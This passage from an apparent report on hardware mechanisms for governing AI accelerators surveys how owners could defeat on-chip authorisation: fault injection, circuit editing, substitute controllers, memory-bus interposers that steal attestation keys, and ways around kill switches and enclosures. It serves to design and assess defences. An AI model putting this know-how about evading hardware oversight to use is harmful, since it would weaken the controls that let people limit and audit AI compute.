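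An outsider also has to find the right wire before editing it. Intel's engineers have the design files, but an attacker has to reconstruct the layout from sample chips. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas et al., 2025) describes using a chemically assisted ion beam to remove the layers of an entire chip from the back for imaging. This is evidence about mapping a chip rather than editing one, but one map serves for every chip with the same layout.

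Petrie's claim is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can edit such chips, but reasonable if it means that most laboratories with an ordinary gallium beam would struggle. Thermo Fisher's newest system is aimed at the generation of chips after today's accelerators, which will have a new type of transistor and power wiring on the back. The share of edits that leave a working chip, measured over many edits on the same modern chip, would settle the matter. There appears to be no public figure for that share, though the strength of the design depends on it more than on beam width.

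Equipment prices allow a better estimate of the cost of machine time than the $100 an hour assumed earlier. Zonenberg and colleagues put a FIB system at several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run. If a system costs $500,000 to buy and $50,000 a year to run, and works nonstop for five years, each hour costs about $17. At that rate, 10,000 one-hour edits on each of 10,000 chips would cost $1.7 billion instead of $10 billion, and $1 billion would pay for about 5,800 edits per chip instead of 1,000.

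Wages would add a lot to this cost, and a tool precise enough for a modern accelerator probably costs more. Still, an attacker who buys machines instead of renting them might be able to afford to edit 1,000 blocks on every chip, provided the edits rarely ruined a chip. A designer who worries about such an attacker should aim for closer to 10,000 blocks.

### Which attacks scale

The table covers attacks on single chips of each type. "Scales" means that an attacker can repeat the attack on many devices at little extra cost, not that the attack would defeat thousands of blocks on one accelerator.

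| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Success rate | Effort for the next chip | Laboratory success or scalable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset fault with a modchip | Xbox 360 | Typically under $100 | Sometimes needs several attempts | Fit a modchip and load the timing file for that revision | Scales |
| Voltage fault on the processor | RP2350, 40 nm | Under $1,000 | 2.5% in one blogger's test of a voltage fault | Repeat the fault; a later revision blocks it | Scales |
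| Voltage fault on the antifuse supply | RP2350, 40 nm | Under $1,000 | Not reported | Modify each chip; a later revision blocks it | Scales to small batches |
| Two electromagnetic faults | RP2350, 40 nm | Not reported | "Reasonable reliability", according to Raspberry Pi | Repeat the faults; a later revision blocks them | Probably scales |
| Two voltage faults | Xbox One, 2013 model | Not reported; the set-up needs only a few wires | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Hours or days of attempts | Laboratory success so far |
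| Laser fault | RP2350, 40 nm | Under €1,000 | Not reported | Grind open each package and aim the laser | Laboratory success so far |
| Antifuse readout | RP2350, 40 nm | $400 to $600 an hour with an operator | Reads pairs of bits reliably | At least a day of work, which destroys the chip | Laboratory success, unless chips share a secret |
| Optical probing | Chips with thinned silicon | Not reported | Not reported | Thin each chip or cut a window | Laboratory technique |
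| Circuit editing | Chip makers' own products | Several hundred thousand dollars | No public figure for modern chips | Repeat every edit | Laboratory technique, unless one edit defeats many blocks |

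## Binding the components of a server to one another

An owner who cannot cheaply disturb or edit a chip may find it easier to replace a part next to it. In the eight-accelerator server, a substitute controller was enough, because the accelerators checked only for an enable signal. Component binding defends against this by making the parts of a server identify one another cryptographically and work only in a combination that the manufacturer or the authoriser has approved. An attacker then has to take over the genuine controller or extract its key, which is harder than fitting another part.

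### How components identify one another

Many server components can identify themselves through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. The exchange begins like the attestation of an H100. One component verifies the other's certificates, sends it a nonce to sign, and compares signed hashes of its firmware and settings with the expected values. The two components can then agree on new secret keys, which they use to encrypt and authenticate later messages. Agreeing on keys is optional, so two components can identify each other and then exchange unprotected messages.

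Gu and colleagues found that, on the H100, the driver on the server's main processor and a small processor inside the accelerator open an SPDM session before the accelerator's main management firmware starts. The two sides derive all the keys for their traffic from one shared secret, with separate keys for commands and for memory transfers. The accelerator proves its identity to the server. An authorisation scheme also needs proof in the other direction, because the accelerator has to detect a substitute controller. SPDM allows this, but both sides then need private keys and certificates.

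A platform certificate is a signed list of the components that a manufacturer built into a server. Buyers can compare it with the server on delivery to detect parts that somebody swapped in transit. Such lists typically identify parts by model and serial number, which an attacker can copy onto a substitute. They are more useful to an honest buyer than to an authoriser who suspects the owner. A list of the components' public keys would be much harder to fake, but it could cover only components that have keys.

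A component could also derive its key from a physical unclonable function (PUF) instead of storing it. Probing the silicon would tend to destroy the manufacturing variations that produce the key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer whose company relies on confidential computing, describes a research programme on signing hardware that uses PUFs. The developer expects the programme to take four years, so this is not an option for the next generation of servers.

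Designers face the same problem inside a chip's package. Recent accelerators combine stacks of memory with chiplets, which are separate pieces of silicon that work together as one chip. Chiplets could use a similar exchange to identify one another, so that an attacker could not replace the one that makes the authorisation check. But replacing a chiplet in a finished package is difficult, so the exchange would mainly protect against substitution during assembly. Memory stacks are harder to include in the exchange because they generally have no private key.

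### When a genuine part answers for a substitute

Identification at start-up proves only that a genuine component was connected at that moment. If the accelerators challenge the controller only when the server starts, the owner can leave the genuine controller connected to sign the nonce and add a substitute that supplies the enable signal from then on. The signatures are all valid, but the genuine controller no longer decides whether the accelerators run.

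O'Gara and colleagues suggest occasional random challenges as a fallback for accelerators that lack the hardware to encrypt their links, though they expect these to be less secure. The challenges would catch an owner who removed the genuine controller after start-up, but not one who left it in place to answer them.

A better solution is to protect important messages with the keys from the SPDM session. The accelerator would accept an enable message only if it carried an authentication code made with the session key and a higher number than the last message. A substitute component could not produce the code without the key, and the accelerator would reject a recorded message because its number would not be higher. A random guess at a 128-bit code would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The accelerator would also have to stop when valid messages stopped arriving, or the owner could avoid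 the check by cutting the connection.

Some of the necessary hardware exists. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 accelerator has dedicated circuits to encrypt its PCIe traffic with the rest of the server. Its faster NVLink connections to other accelerators would probably need similar circuits. Nvidia's Blackwell servers already encrypt links between accelerators. Smaller parts such as fans and power supplies are unlikely to get encryption hardware, so the check should not depend on signals from them.

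Encrypted traffic shows which component sent a message, but not whether that component is working properly. An owner could still make the genuine controller send valid enable messages by exploiting a flaw in its firmware or by feeding it false readings of how much the accelerators have worked. Binding therefore makes it harder to substitute components but does little against other ways of defeating a check.

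### The interposer attacks of 2025

Confidential computing is the closest thing to component binding that companies have deployed at scale. Like component binding, it depends on private keys inside processors, signed reports and encrypted traffic. The processor encrypts the data it writes to memory so that the server's operator cannot read it. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on these systems that used an interposer between the processor and its memory.

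| Attack | Type of memory | Systems affected | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Corruption or replay of encrypted memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | A key that signs false attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer generation | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD system |

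The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. According to the researchers' account in The Hacker News (2025), their interposer behaves normally at first, and they can later switch it to redirect protected memory addresses. A test at start-up would therefore find nothing wrong.

The other two attacks show that such equipment has become much cheaper. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for an interposer set-up, but built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand equipment and simple tools. According to the forum post, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, while Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

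All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same data encrypted with the same key always looks the same in memory. Early versions of SGX used a stronger method but protected at most 256 megabytes, according to Goodin. Server processors may have to encrypt terabytes, and the stronger method would slow them down considerably.

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's attestation, although Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from an Nvidia accelerator. An H100 in confidential mode works with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. Gu and colleagues explain that this virtual machine fully controls the accelerator's configuration, so an attacker who compromises it also undermines the accelerator's protection. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could forge the report that the virtual machine was genuine.

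They then presented an attestation report from an Nvidia accelerator in a different computer as if it were their own. Goodin explains that this worked because the report is not tied to a particular virtual machine. The workload passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any of the protections. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as offering the affected feature.

A stolen key would not unlock an accelerator that checks its own licences, but an authoriser who relied on attestation reports could no longer be sure which machine had done the work. If the authorisation check ran in a protected part of the main processor, an owner with a stolen key could replace the check with a fake that produced valid reports.

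A stolen key is also useful on other machines. Intel's SGX and TDX both base their attestation on the same Intel-signed component, and Chuang and colleagues broke both by extracting that component's key. According to Goodin, even a processor from another manufacturer can then produce reports that appear to come from Intel's protected hardware. An attacker therefore has to extract the key from only one server and can use it elsewhere until Intel revokes it.

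### What the manufacturers changed

Intel maintains in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, while the two earlier attacks concerned the third generation. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to its accelerators.

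Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a firmware update cannot change the memory encryption circuit in its current processors, so an update could not repair them. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes updates released in December 2025 for a different flaw, which firmware could mitigate. That attack also required physical access and was also outside AMD's threat model. Like Intel's processors, an accelerator with a flaw in its binding circuits would remain vulnerable for as long as its owner kept it.

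Most of the changes since then concern where a server is and who controls it. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. Intel has published a specification, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. When the forum post appeared, Intel had not released the tools for it, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. Proof of Cloud, a separate scheme, uses human witnesses to verify that a hosting provider controls the hardware, but they have to do this for every processor.

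These measures make sense for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about impostors. They give an authoriser much less assurance, because the operator who signs the endorsement may be the attacker. An inspector's signature would be better evidence, but the inspector would have to return often enough to notice an attack that takes 15 minutes.

Some attacks on the links between components do not require physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on Infinity Fabric, the interconnect that joins the pieces of silicon in AMD's server processors. A malicious operator can use the attack to read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The researchers report that it works every time. The flaw is in how the processor sets up the routes between components, all of which are genuine, so authenticating them would not prevent the attack.

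### Fourteen parts and one key

Component failures are a problem for any binding scheme. If a server works only when every component is present, one broken network card stops eight expensive accelerators. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can make a scheme tolerate some failures. It divides a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can restore the key and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

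In the simplest case, two shares are enough to recover the key. The designer chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each component one point on it. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point is not enough, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. To require 11 shares, the designer uses a polynomial of degree 10, which takes 11 points to determine. Real schemes do this arithmetic modulo a large prime number.

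Suppose a server has eight accelerators, two main processors, three network cards and a controller. Each of the 14 parts holds a share of a key that the server needs to start, and any 11 shares are enough to reconstruct the key. The table compares this threshold with stricter ones, assuming that each part independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. The last column covers 1,250 servers, or 10,000 accelerators.

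| Shares needed | Parts that can fail or be missing | Chance that a server stops in a month | Servers stopped per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 13% | 164 |
| 13 | 1 | 0.8% | About 10 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.4 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.0009% | 0.01 |

The server cannot distinguish a part that has failed from one that the owner has removed. With a threshold of 11, the owner can replace any three parts, and the remaining 11 will still restore the key. If only the controller checks licences, the owner can replace it as one of the three. The owner gains nothing by replacing the accelerators, which do the computing, but can choose any three of the other six parts.

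The designer could prevent this by making the controller's share compulsory. They could split the key into two halves, give one to the controller and divide the other among the remaining 13 parts. The server would then stop whenever its controller failed, so it would have no fault tolerance for the part that matters most to the check.

Alternatively, every part could verify the licence itself before releasing its share. An owner without a licence would then have to defeat 11 parts. Six of these could be the processors, network cards and controller, which may be easier targets, but the other five would have to be accelerators. This is much better than relying on one controller. It is still weaker in one respect than having eight accelerators that each make their own check and need no common key, because the owner would have to defeat all eight to use them all.

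The full key has to be restored somewhere, and an attacker who reads it there no longer needs the shares. If the server assembles the key in the main processor's encrypted memory, the interposer attacks could expose it. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the danger on Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers all held the same master key inside SGX. Extracting a private key from one computer gave them the master key for the whole network. Each server should therefore have a different key.

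Threshold cryptography avoids reconstructing the key. Each component uses its share to compute part of a signature or decryption, and the partial results combine into the same answer that the full key would give. According to the forum post, this joint computation takes extra time and network traffic. That would matter little for a licence that the server checks once a day, but it would be too slow for encrypting the constant traffic between accelerators.

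### Components that keep checking one another

Components can also bind themselves together without a common key. Each one keeps an encrypted session with the others and stops working if too many of them disappear or fail verification. The 14 parts of the example server would need 91 sessions if every pair had one, which is manageable. Ten thousand accelerators would need about 50 million, so in a large cluster each component can check only some of the others.

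Researchers have developed collective attestation for this purpose, mostly for networks of small devices. The devices often form a tree, in which each device verifies those directly below it, adds up how many passed and sends the total upwards. If every device checks ten others, four levels below the top are enough for 10,000 devices, and the outside verifier reads only one report. But an attacker who compromises a device near the top can falsify the results for everything beneath it.

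Overlapping checks would reduce this risk. Suppose five randomly chosen devices verify each component, and the attacker has compromised 10% of all devices. A substitute escapes detection only if all five of its checkers are compromised, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The assignments have to be unpredictable and change regularly, because an attacker who knows them can target the five devices that check a particular component. The benefit disappears if the attacker can use one flaw to compromise every device.

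Some designs add a heartbeat, a signed message that each device sends at short intervals. This detects physical tampering only if the device is offline for long enough to miss a message. A one-minute heartbeat would reveal that a server was off for 15 minutes while somebody fitted an interposer, but it would also flag servers that were off for repairs or because of a power cut. After the tampering, the server's processor would have the same key and firmware as before, so identification alone would not reveal the interposer.

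The accelerators have to verify the other components and stop working if verification fails, because they are the one part the owner cannot usefully fake. If enforcement were left to the processors, network cards and controller, the owner could replace them all with substitutes that approve one another. Each accelerator therefore needs tamper-resistant circuits inside it. Binding can extend the protection of these circuits to the rest of the server, but it cannot replace them.

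The same technique could limit how many accelerators work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a fixed set, accelerators exchange data at high speed only within a predefined group. With an adjustable cap, each accelerator authenticates the others it communicates with and accepts only a permitted number, which a regulator or another trusted party can change.

An attacker could get around either limit by compromising one accelerator in each group and using it as a bridge to the other groups. Training can often proceed separately in each group as long as the groups occasionally exchange averaged results. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, the attacker would need to compromise 1,250 if the groups had eight accelerators each, or ten if they had 1,000 each. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that data could travel through the main processors instead of the direct links between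 accelerators, though more slowly. An attacker therefore has more ways around limits on cluster size than around a check in each accelerator, and better methods for training over slow connections will weaken these limits.

### Paired parts in phones, cars and consoles

Manufacturers have paired components in consumer products for decades, and the results suggest what to expect in servers. Engine immobilisers, which prevent a car from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key, are probably the greatest success. Car theft fell considerably in many European countries after the EU made immobilisers compulsory in new cars in 1998, although other security improvements contributed.

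Thieves later got around them without breaking the cryptography. Garages need to program new keys for customers who have lost theirs, and thieves obtained devices that do this through the car's diagnostic socket. More recently, they have used devices that connect to a car's internal wiring and send a false message that the key is valid. On the affected models, other components accept this message without authenticating the sender, much as the eight accelerators accept any enable signal.

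Microsoft paired the disc drive of each Xbox 360 with its console, using a different key for each console. Owners who wanted to play copied games kept the genuine drive and changed its firmware so that it reported copied discs as originals. The drive still had the right key and passed the console's test. Pairing prevented a simple exchange of drives but did not ensure that the drive identified discs correctly.

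Pairing can harm legitimate owners. Apple paired the fingerprint sensor in its phones with the main processor, partly so that nobody could fit a malicious sensor. In 2016, a software update disabled phones whose sensors independent workshops had replaced. Apple apologised and restored the phones, but not the fingerprint function. Critics argue that manufacturers use pairing to force customers to pay for authorised repairs and to make used parts worthless. Oregon restricted pairing by law in 2024.

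The objection would apply to accelerators too. If only Nvidia could approve a replacement network card, it could charge what it liked for approval, refuse cards from competitors or stop supporting older servers. An authoriser could partly address this by approving any component that meets a published standard and letting independent workshops request approval. But every additional workshop is another place where an attacker might get a substitute approved.

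None of these examples involved an attacker with $1 billion. They suggest that pairing works against people who would otherwise just swap a part, and that more determined attackers turn to unauthenticated signals, the firmware of genuine parts and the repair procedure.

### Repair and re-enrolment

Repairs would be frequent in a large cluster. O'Gara and colleagues describe the failure rate of accelerators and network equipment as "non-negligible" but give no figure. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and attributed 148 of them to faulty accelerators and 72 to the accelerators' memory. Together, these faults correspond to about 9% of the accelerators per year. At the same rate, a cluster of 10,000 would have around 900 such faults a year, or two to three a day. Some of Meta's faults probably cleared after a restart, so the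 number of replacements would be lower.

Replacing a component requires re-enrolment, so that the other components will accept the new part. The new part would first prove its identity to the authoriser, which would then sign a new list of the server's components that includes the new part and excludes the old one. The remaining components would verify the signature and replace their stored list if the new one had a higher version number. O'Gara and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a fixed set of accelerators can be updated securely in this way.

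An attacker who can get a substitute onto the list no longer has to defeat the binding. Bribing a technician or falsely reporting a failure might be enough for one server. The key that signs the lists is much more valuable to an attacker, because a thief could use it to enrol substitutes in every server, which would be another common-mode failure.

Even a genuine repair can look like an attack. According to an NVIDIA advisory, the company repairs some accelerators of the H100's generation by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. This changes the hardware measurements in their attestation reports, so the repaired accelerators failed attestation with older drivers. NVIDIA fixed this with a driver update and advised customers to show the advisory to their security teams to confirm that the failures did not come from a breach. The explanation was reasonable, but an authoriser who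 often receives such advisories might start accepting them without investigation, and an attacker could then pass off tampering as a repair.

If the 14-part server gives each replacement part a new share of the same key, the retired part still holds a valid share. An owner who kept 11 retired parts and could read their shares could restore the key without any of the parts now in the server. Issuing new shares to all the parts after every repair prevents this, because the old shares can't be combined with the new ones. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement works similarly, in that a factory reset gives the processor a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one.

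The authoriser could also use the number of repairs as evidence of tampering. Suppose 1% of controllers fail each year. An owner with 1,250 servers should request 12 or 13 replacement controllers a year. An owner who tried to avoid suspicion by requesting only twice that number would need about 50 years to enrol a substitute in every server, even if every replacement were a substitute. The authoriser could apply stricter rules to controllers than to network cards, and require owners to return the failed part before it approved a new one.

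These rules would not help if the attacker had the signing key or needed to replace only a few parts, such as the ten bridges between large groups. They would also delay repairs. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators with two or three faults a day, a week's wait for each approval would leave up to about 20 accelerators out of use at any time. If one missing accelerator kept its whole server from starting, the number would rise to about 140.

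## Safety modules and secure enclosures

A designer can put the authorisation check in one safety module and concentrate on protecting that module, instead of spreading the check over thousands of circuits. The module is separate from the accelerator's computing logic and monitors, permits or stops the accelerator's work. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple. It combines a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and enforces rules, with a secure enclosure that protects the processor and the accelerator from physical tampering by the owner.

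The original aim, set out in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, was to develop open-source mechanisms that would withstand tampering even by states. Petrie and Aarne were more cautious in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (April 2025). They thought that states could probably compromise the best existing enclosures and that the cost of each additional breach was hard to estimate. That cost is the most important number for a scheme that can tolerate fifty unlocked chips but not 10,000.

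### What the guarantee processor does

A guarantee processor could check licences and keep a usage allowance, like the controller in the eight-accelerator server. Unlike security blocks, which only count operations, it could also verify what the accelerator is doing, such as how much computation has gone into training a model. It would then sign a certificate that the work met the rule, so the owner would not have to show the model to an inspector.

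To verify such claims, the processor has to repeat some of the accelerator's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the capacity of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's total. It should still be simple enough for outsiders to audit. Parties who distrust one another could install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's answer, but an error in the rules the processors run would still affect all three.

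The rules can change after the chip is sold. The processor accepts an update only if a set number of designated parties have signed it, and some kinds of update can require more signatures. Dalrymple (also known as Davidad) wants updates to be possible about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an emergency (*flexHEG*, conference talk). An owner might refuse to install a stricter rule, so Petrie and Aarne would combine updates with licences. Each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules that the processor may run.

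### Watching the accelerator or holding its keys

The easiest guarantee processor to add is one that monitors the accelerator but cannot stop it from working. It could plug into a spare slot in the server, read the accelerator's memory and measure its power consumption. The owner could unplug it, though an inspector might notice that the reports had stopped. The owner could also leave it connected and feed it false data, because its readings pass through other components before reaching it.

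Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass to reach the accelerator. The interlock can stop the flow as well as observe it, and can encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure so that only approved accelerators can read it.

The closer the interlock is to the computing circuits, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with other accelerators over NVLink, and 128 over the PCIe connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take the equivalent of about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power, respectively. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption more efficiently.

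They consider the network card the most promising place for an outside developer to start, because server operators can already replace it with another manufacturer's. The guarantee processors in a cluster would set up their encrypted connections as follows:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads from this list where its own accelerator will send data.
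3. It obtains the recipients' public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a stored table.
4. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key separately for each approved recipient and sends it.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender also has approval.
7. They load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

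With one key per sender, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators needs only 10,000 session keys rather than one for every pair. But every recipient of a sender's data also holds the key needed to imitate that sender, so an attacker who compromises one module could send false data in the name of others. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of what they have sent with their private keys, which the recipients do not have.

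If the owner removes the module from one accelerator, that accelerator can no longer communicate with the rest of the cluster. But an owner who removes all the modules can fit ordinary network cards and build a new cluster without encryption. NVLink traffic also bypasses the network card, so the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack could train a model together without using the interlock. An interlock in the network card therefore works only if the enclosure also prevents the owner from replacing the card and the rules limit what accelerators can do over NVLink.

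Removing the module has a lasting effect on the accelerator only if the accelerator depends on something that the module holds, such as the key to its encrypted firmware or the tuning data it needs to run. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker with one unencrypted copy of the firmware or data could run every chip, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. A different secret for each chip would avoid this problem, but the accelerator's own circuits would have to check for it regularly. The manufacturer would then have to change the chip, so the interlock would lose much of the advantage of being an add-on.

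### What happens when the module is cut out

Two other recent designs also add a separate safety component, but neither makes the accelerator depend on it.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when an outside monitor sends a 64-byte encrypted message. The circuit reads the message from data on its way to the GPU's memory, authenticates it with a stored secret key, and uses a counter to reject old messages. Forzani verified the circuit in simulation on two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, but did not make a chip. Authentication takes about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a microsecond at a typical accelerator's clock speed.

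Forzani claims that no software can bypass the circuit, but the claim does not cover an owner who alters the chip. Such an owner could cut the circuit's output, and the GPU would keep running because it needs no approval. Blocking the trigger would have the same effect. Forzani tried to hide the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences that only the AI model could decode, but found that statistical analysis could detect these sentences.

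The same circuit could protect against removal if its default were reversed, so that the GPU stopped unless it kept receiving valid messages. The circuit would also have to perform an operation the GPU needs, as a security block does. It takes up less than a millionth of a large GPU's area, so even a thousand copies would occupy less than 0.1%. But an attacker who read a shared secret key from one copy could satisfy them all.

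Some responses to the trigger are also easier for an attacker to undo than others. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), another Princeton thesis, slows a GPU without stopping it by reducing the number of memory banks that its cores can use. If each core had its own switch for its memory banks, an attacker would have to alter many switches, unless they all obeyed one signal that the attacker could alter instead.

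*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes a second layer of silicon stacked on the AI chip in a vehicle, drone or other device. Vertical connections let the layer monitor heat and activity in each part of the main chip. The layer also runs backup AI models that can take over if an attacker deceives the main model, for example with false sensor data. It also checks that the device complies with local rules as it moves between jurisdictions.

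In this design, the owner wants the safety layer to work and the attacker is usually an outsider. Kurshan and colleagues stress fast local responses and protection when the network fails, rather than resistance to an owner with laboratory tools. They also want the main chip to need few changes, so it would probably keep computing if somebody disabled the layer. Stacking makes the layer hard to remove physically, but an attacker would only need to disable it.

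| Design | What the module does | If an attacker cuts it out | What is assumed about tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG that only watches | Reads memory and power consumption | The accelerator runs on, but the reports stop | An enclosure or an inspector will reveal the removal |
| FlexHEG interlock in the network card | Controls and encrypts network traffic | The accelerator loses its approved cluster, but can join one with ordinary cards | The enclosure prevents replacement of the card |
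| FlexHEG interlock inside the accelerator | Controls everything that enters the chip | The accelerator receives no data unless the attacker rebuilds the path | Editing the chip costs too much |
| Forzani's kill switch | Stops or slows the GPU on a trigger | The GPU runs on and nobody can stop it | The attacker uses only software |
| 3D Guard-Layer | Monitors the chip and provides backup models | The main chip probably runs on without supervision | The owner wants to keep the layer |

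### How an enclosure works

An enclosure has to detect an intrusion and respond before the attacker reaches anything useful. In a typical design, a film or board with fine conductive tracks surrounds the electronics. The tracks wind back and forth so densely that a drill or probe would break one or connect two. A monitoring circuit measures the tracks' resistance or capacitance and raises an alarm if the value changes.

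Other sensors measure temperature, radiation, light and supply voltage to detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. Temperature matters partly because very cold memory chips keep their contents for some time without power, so an attacker could freeze the module before cutting its power. Another method broadcasts radio waves inside the casing and measures how they reflect, since any object that enters changes the reflections. According to Petrie and Aarne, tests of one such prototype had so far used only metal probes.

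A battery keeps the sensors working when the server is off. If they draw 10 microamperes, a 1,000 milliampere-hour battery lasts about 11 years, but at 100 microamperes it lasts just over one. The keys are usually stored in memory that loses its contents without power, so they are lost if the battery runs out. An accelerator that sat in a warehouse for too long would have to go back to the manufacturer.

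When the monitoring circuit raises an alarm, it zeroises the keys, usually within milliseconds. This protects secrets, but it stops an accelerator only if the accelerator needs those keys to run. Otherwise the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to do this. One is to release a stored electrical charge that damages the circuits, which could be added to existing accelerators. Another is to program antifuses throughout the chip that then block its operation, but these would have to be part of the chip's design.

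*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Security BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes eight trials of small explosive charges meant to destroy Nvidia P100 chips. In three, the chip survived or the charge had no clear effect. A product would also need permits and a container that protected the people handling it, requirements that few data centres are likely to accept.

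### Covers that need no battery

If the cover is itself a physical unclonable function (PUF), damage to it destroys the key even while the power is off. At each start, a circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties, derives the key from them, and uses it to decrypt the module's firmware. In 2018, German researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC built covers of this kind that also detected broken and short-circuited tracks.

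This removes the need for a battery and makes shipping and storage simpler, but Petrie and Aarne describe three weaknesses. Deriving the key may take seconds, so the cover may react too slowly to an attack on a running module unless ordinary sensors supplement it. When the module uses the key, the key has to pass through wires and registers, where an attacker might read it with a probe or a laser. And if the key only protects firmware that is the same on every chip, one leaked copy of the firmware makes the cover pointless.

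Davidad would combine the two methods by putting sensors on the boundary and fuses between layers of PUFs that generate the keys to the accelerator's memory. Cutting the device open should leave an attacker with a chip that neither computes nor reveals its data. He thinks this is possible, but considers protection against physical attacks "less clearly possible" than software without exploitable bugs.

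### Test levels and the record of commercial modules

The hardware security modules of banks and certificate authorities have had such enclosures for decades. The US government standard FIPS 140-3 sets four levels of protection for them. Their physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components, with no special protection |
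| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that reveal an intrusion |
| 3 | A strong casing, and erasure of keys when somebody opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors on every side that trigger erasure if anything penetrates the casing, with active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature and against fault injection |

Many commercial modules do not respond to an intrusion. Entrust's *Physical Security* explains that the company's nShield Edge relies on hard epoxy around the electronics and a seal on the outer casing. An inspector can examine only the seal, because the casing hides the epoxy. These protections may be enough for a bank that checks its own equipment, but an attacker who owns the device can take as long as necessary to open it.

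Level 4 devices are rare. IBM's 4758, which became available in 1998, reached that level under an earlier version of the standard, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, which conflicts with the expert's recollection that researchers had broken every security module they obtained. Neither account is strong evidence about Level 4 devices, because the devices are expensive and few researchers have one to attack, and the expert may have been thinking of lower levels.

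In the best-known break of an IBM module, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from a 4758 in 2001 without tampering with its enclosure. They used a flaw in the software that answered users' requests, and needed permissions that a bank employee might have and about $1,000 of equipment. In 2019, researchers from the security firm Ledger used software flaws to extract all the secrets from another manufacturer's module over its normal interface.

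Enclosures can also leave sensitive parts outside. In 2008, another Cambridge team defeated the tamper protection of two widely used payment terminals that had passed security evaluations. The team could reach a line that carried card data without setting off the sensors.

A guarantee processor would face the same kinds of attack. It would have to run complicated rules, accept updates and process data that the owner supplies, so an attacker would have more software to search for flaws than in a circuit that only verifies signatures. Davidad argues that developers can remove such flaws with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Formal verification would have been a better defence against the attacks of 2001 and 2019 than a thicker enclosure, provided the specification was correct.

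An authoriser also cannot learn from FIPS certification what a breach would cost. A laboratory tests whether a module meets the listed requirements, but does not measure how much a state would have to spend to breach the hundredth copy. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that the standard's designers did not explicitly have states in mind as attackers.

### Heat, power and cables

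O'Gara and colleagues observe that nobody has tested anti-tamper techniques extensively on high-performance AI chips. The most obvious difference between these chips and security cards is heat. A security card powered only by a standard PCIe slot can use at most 75 watts, while an Nvidia B200 accelerator can use 1,200.

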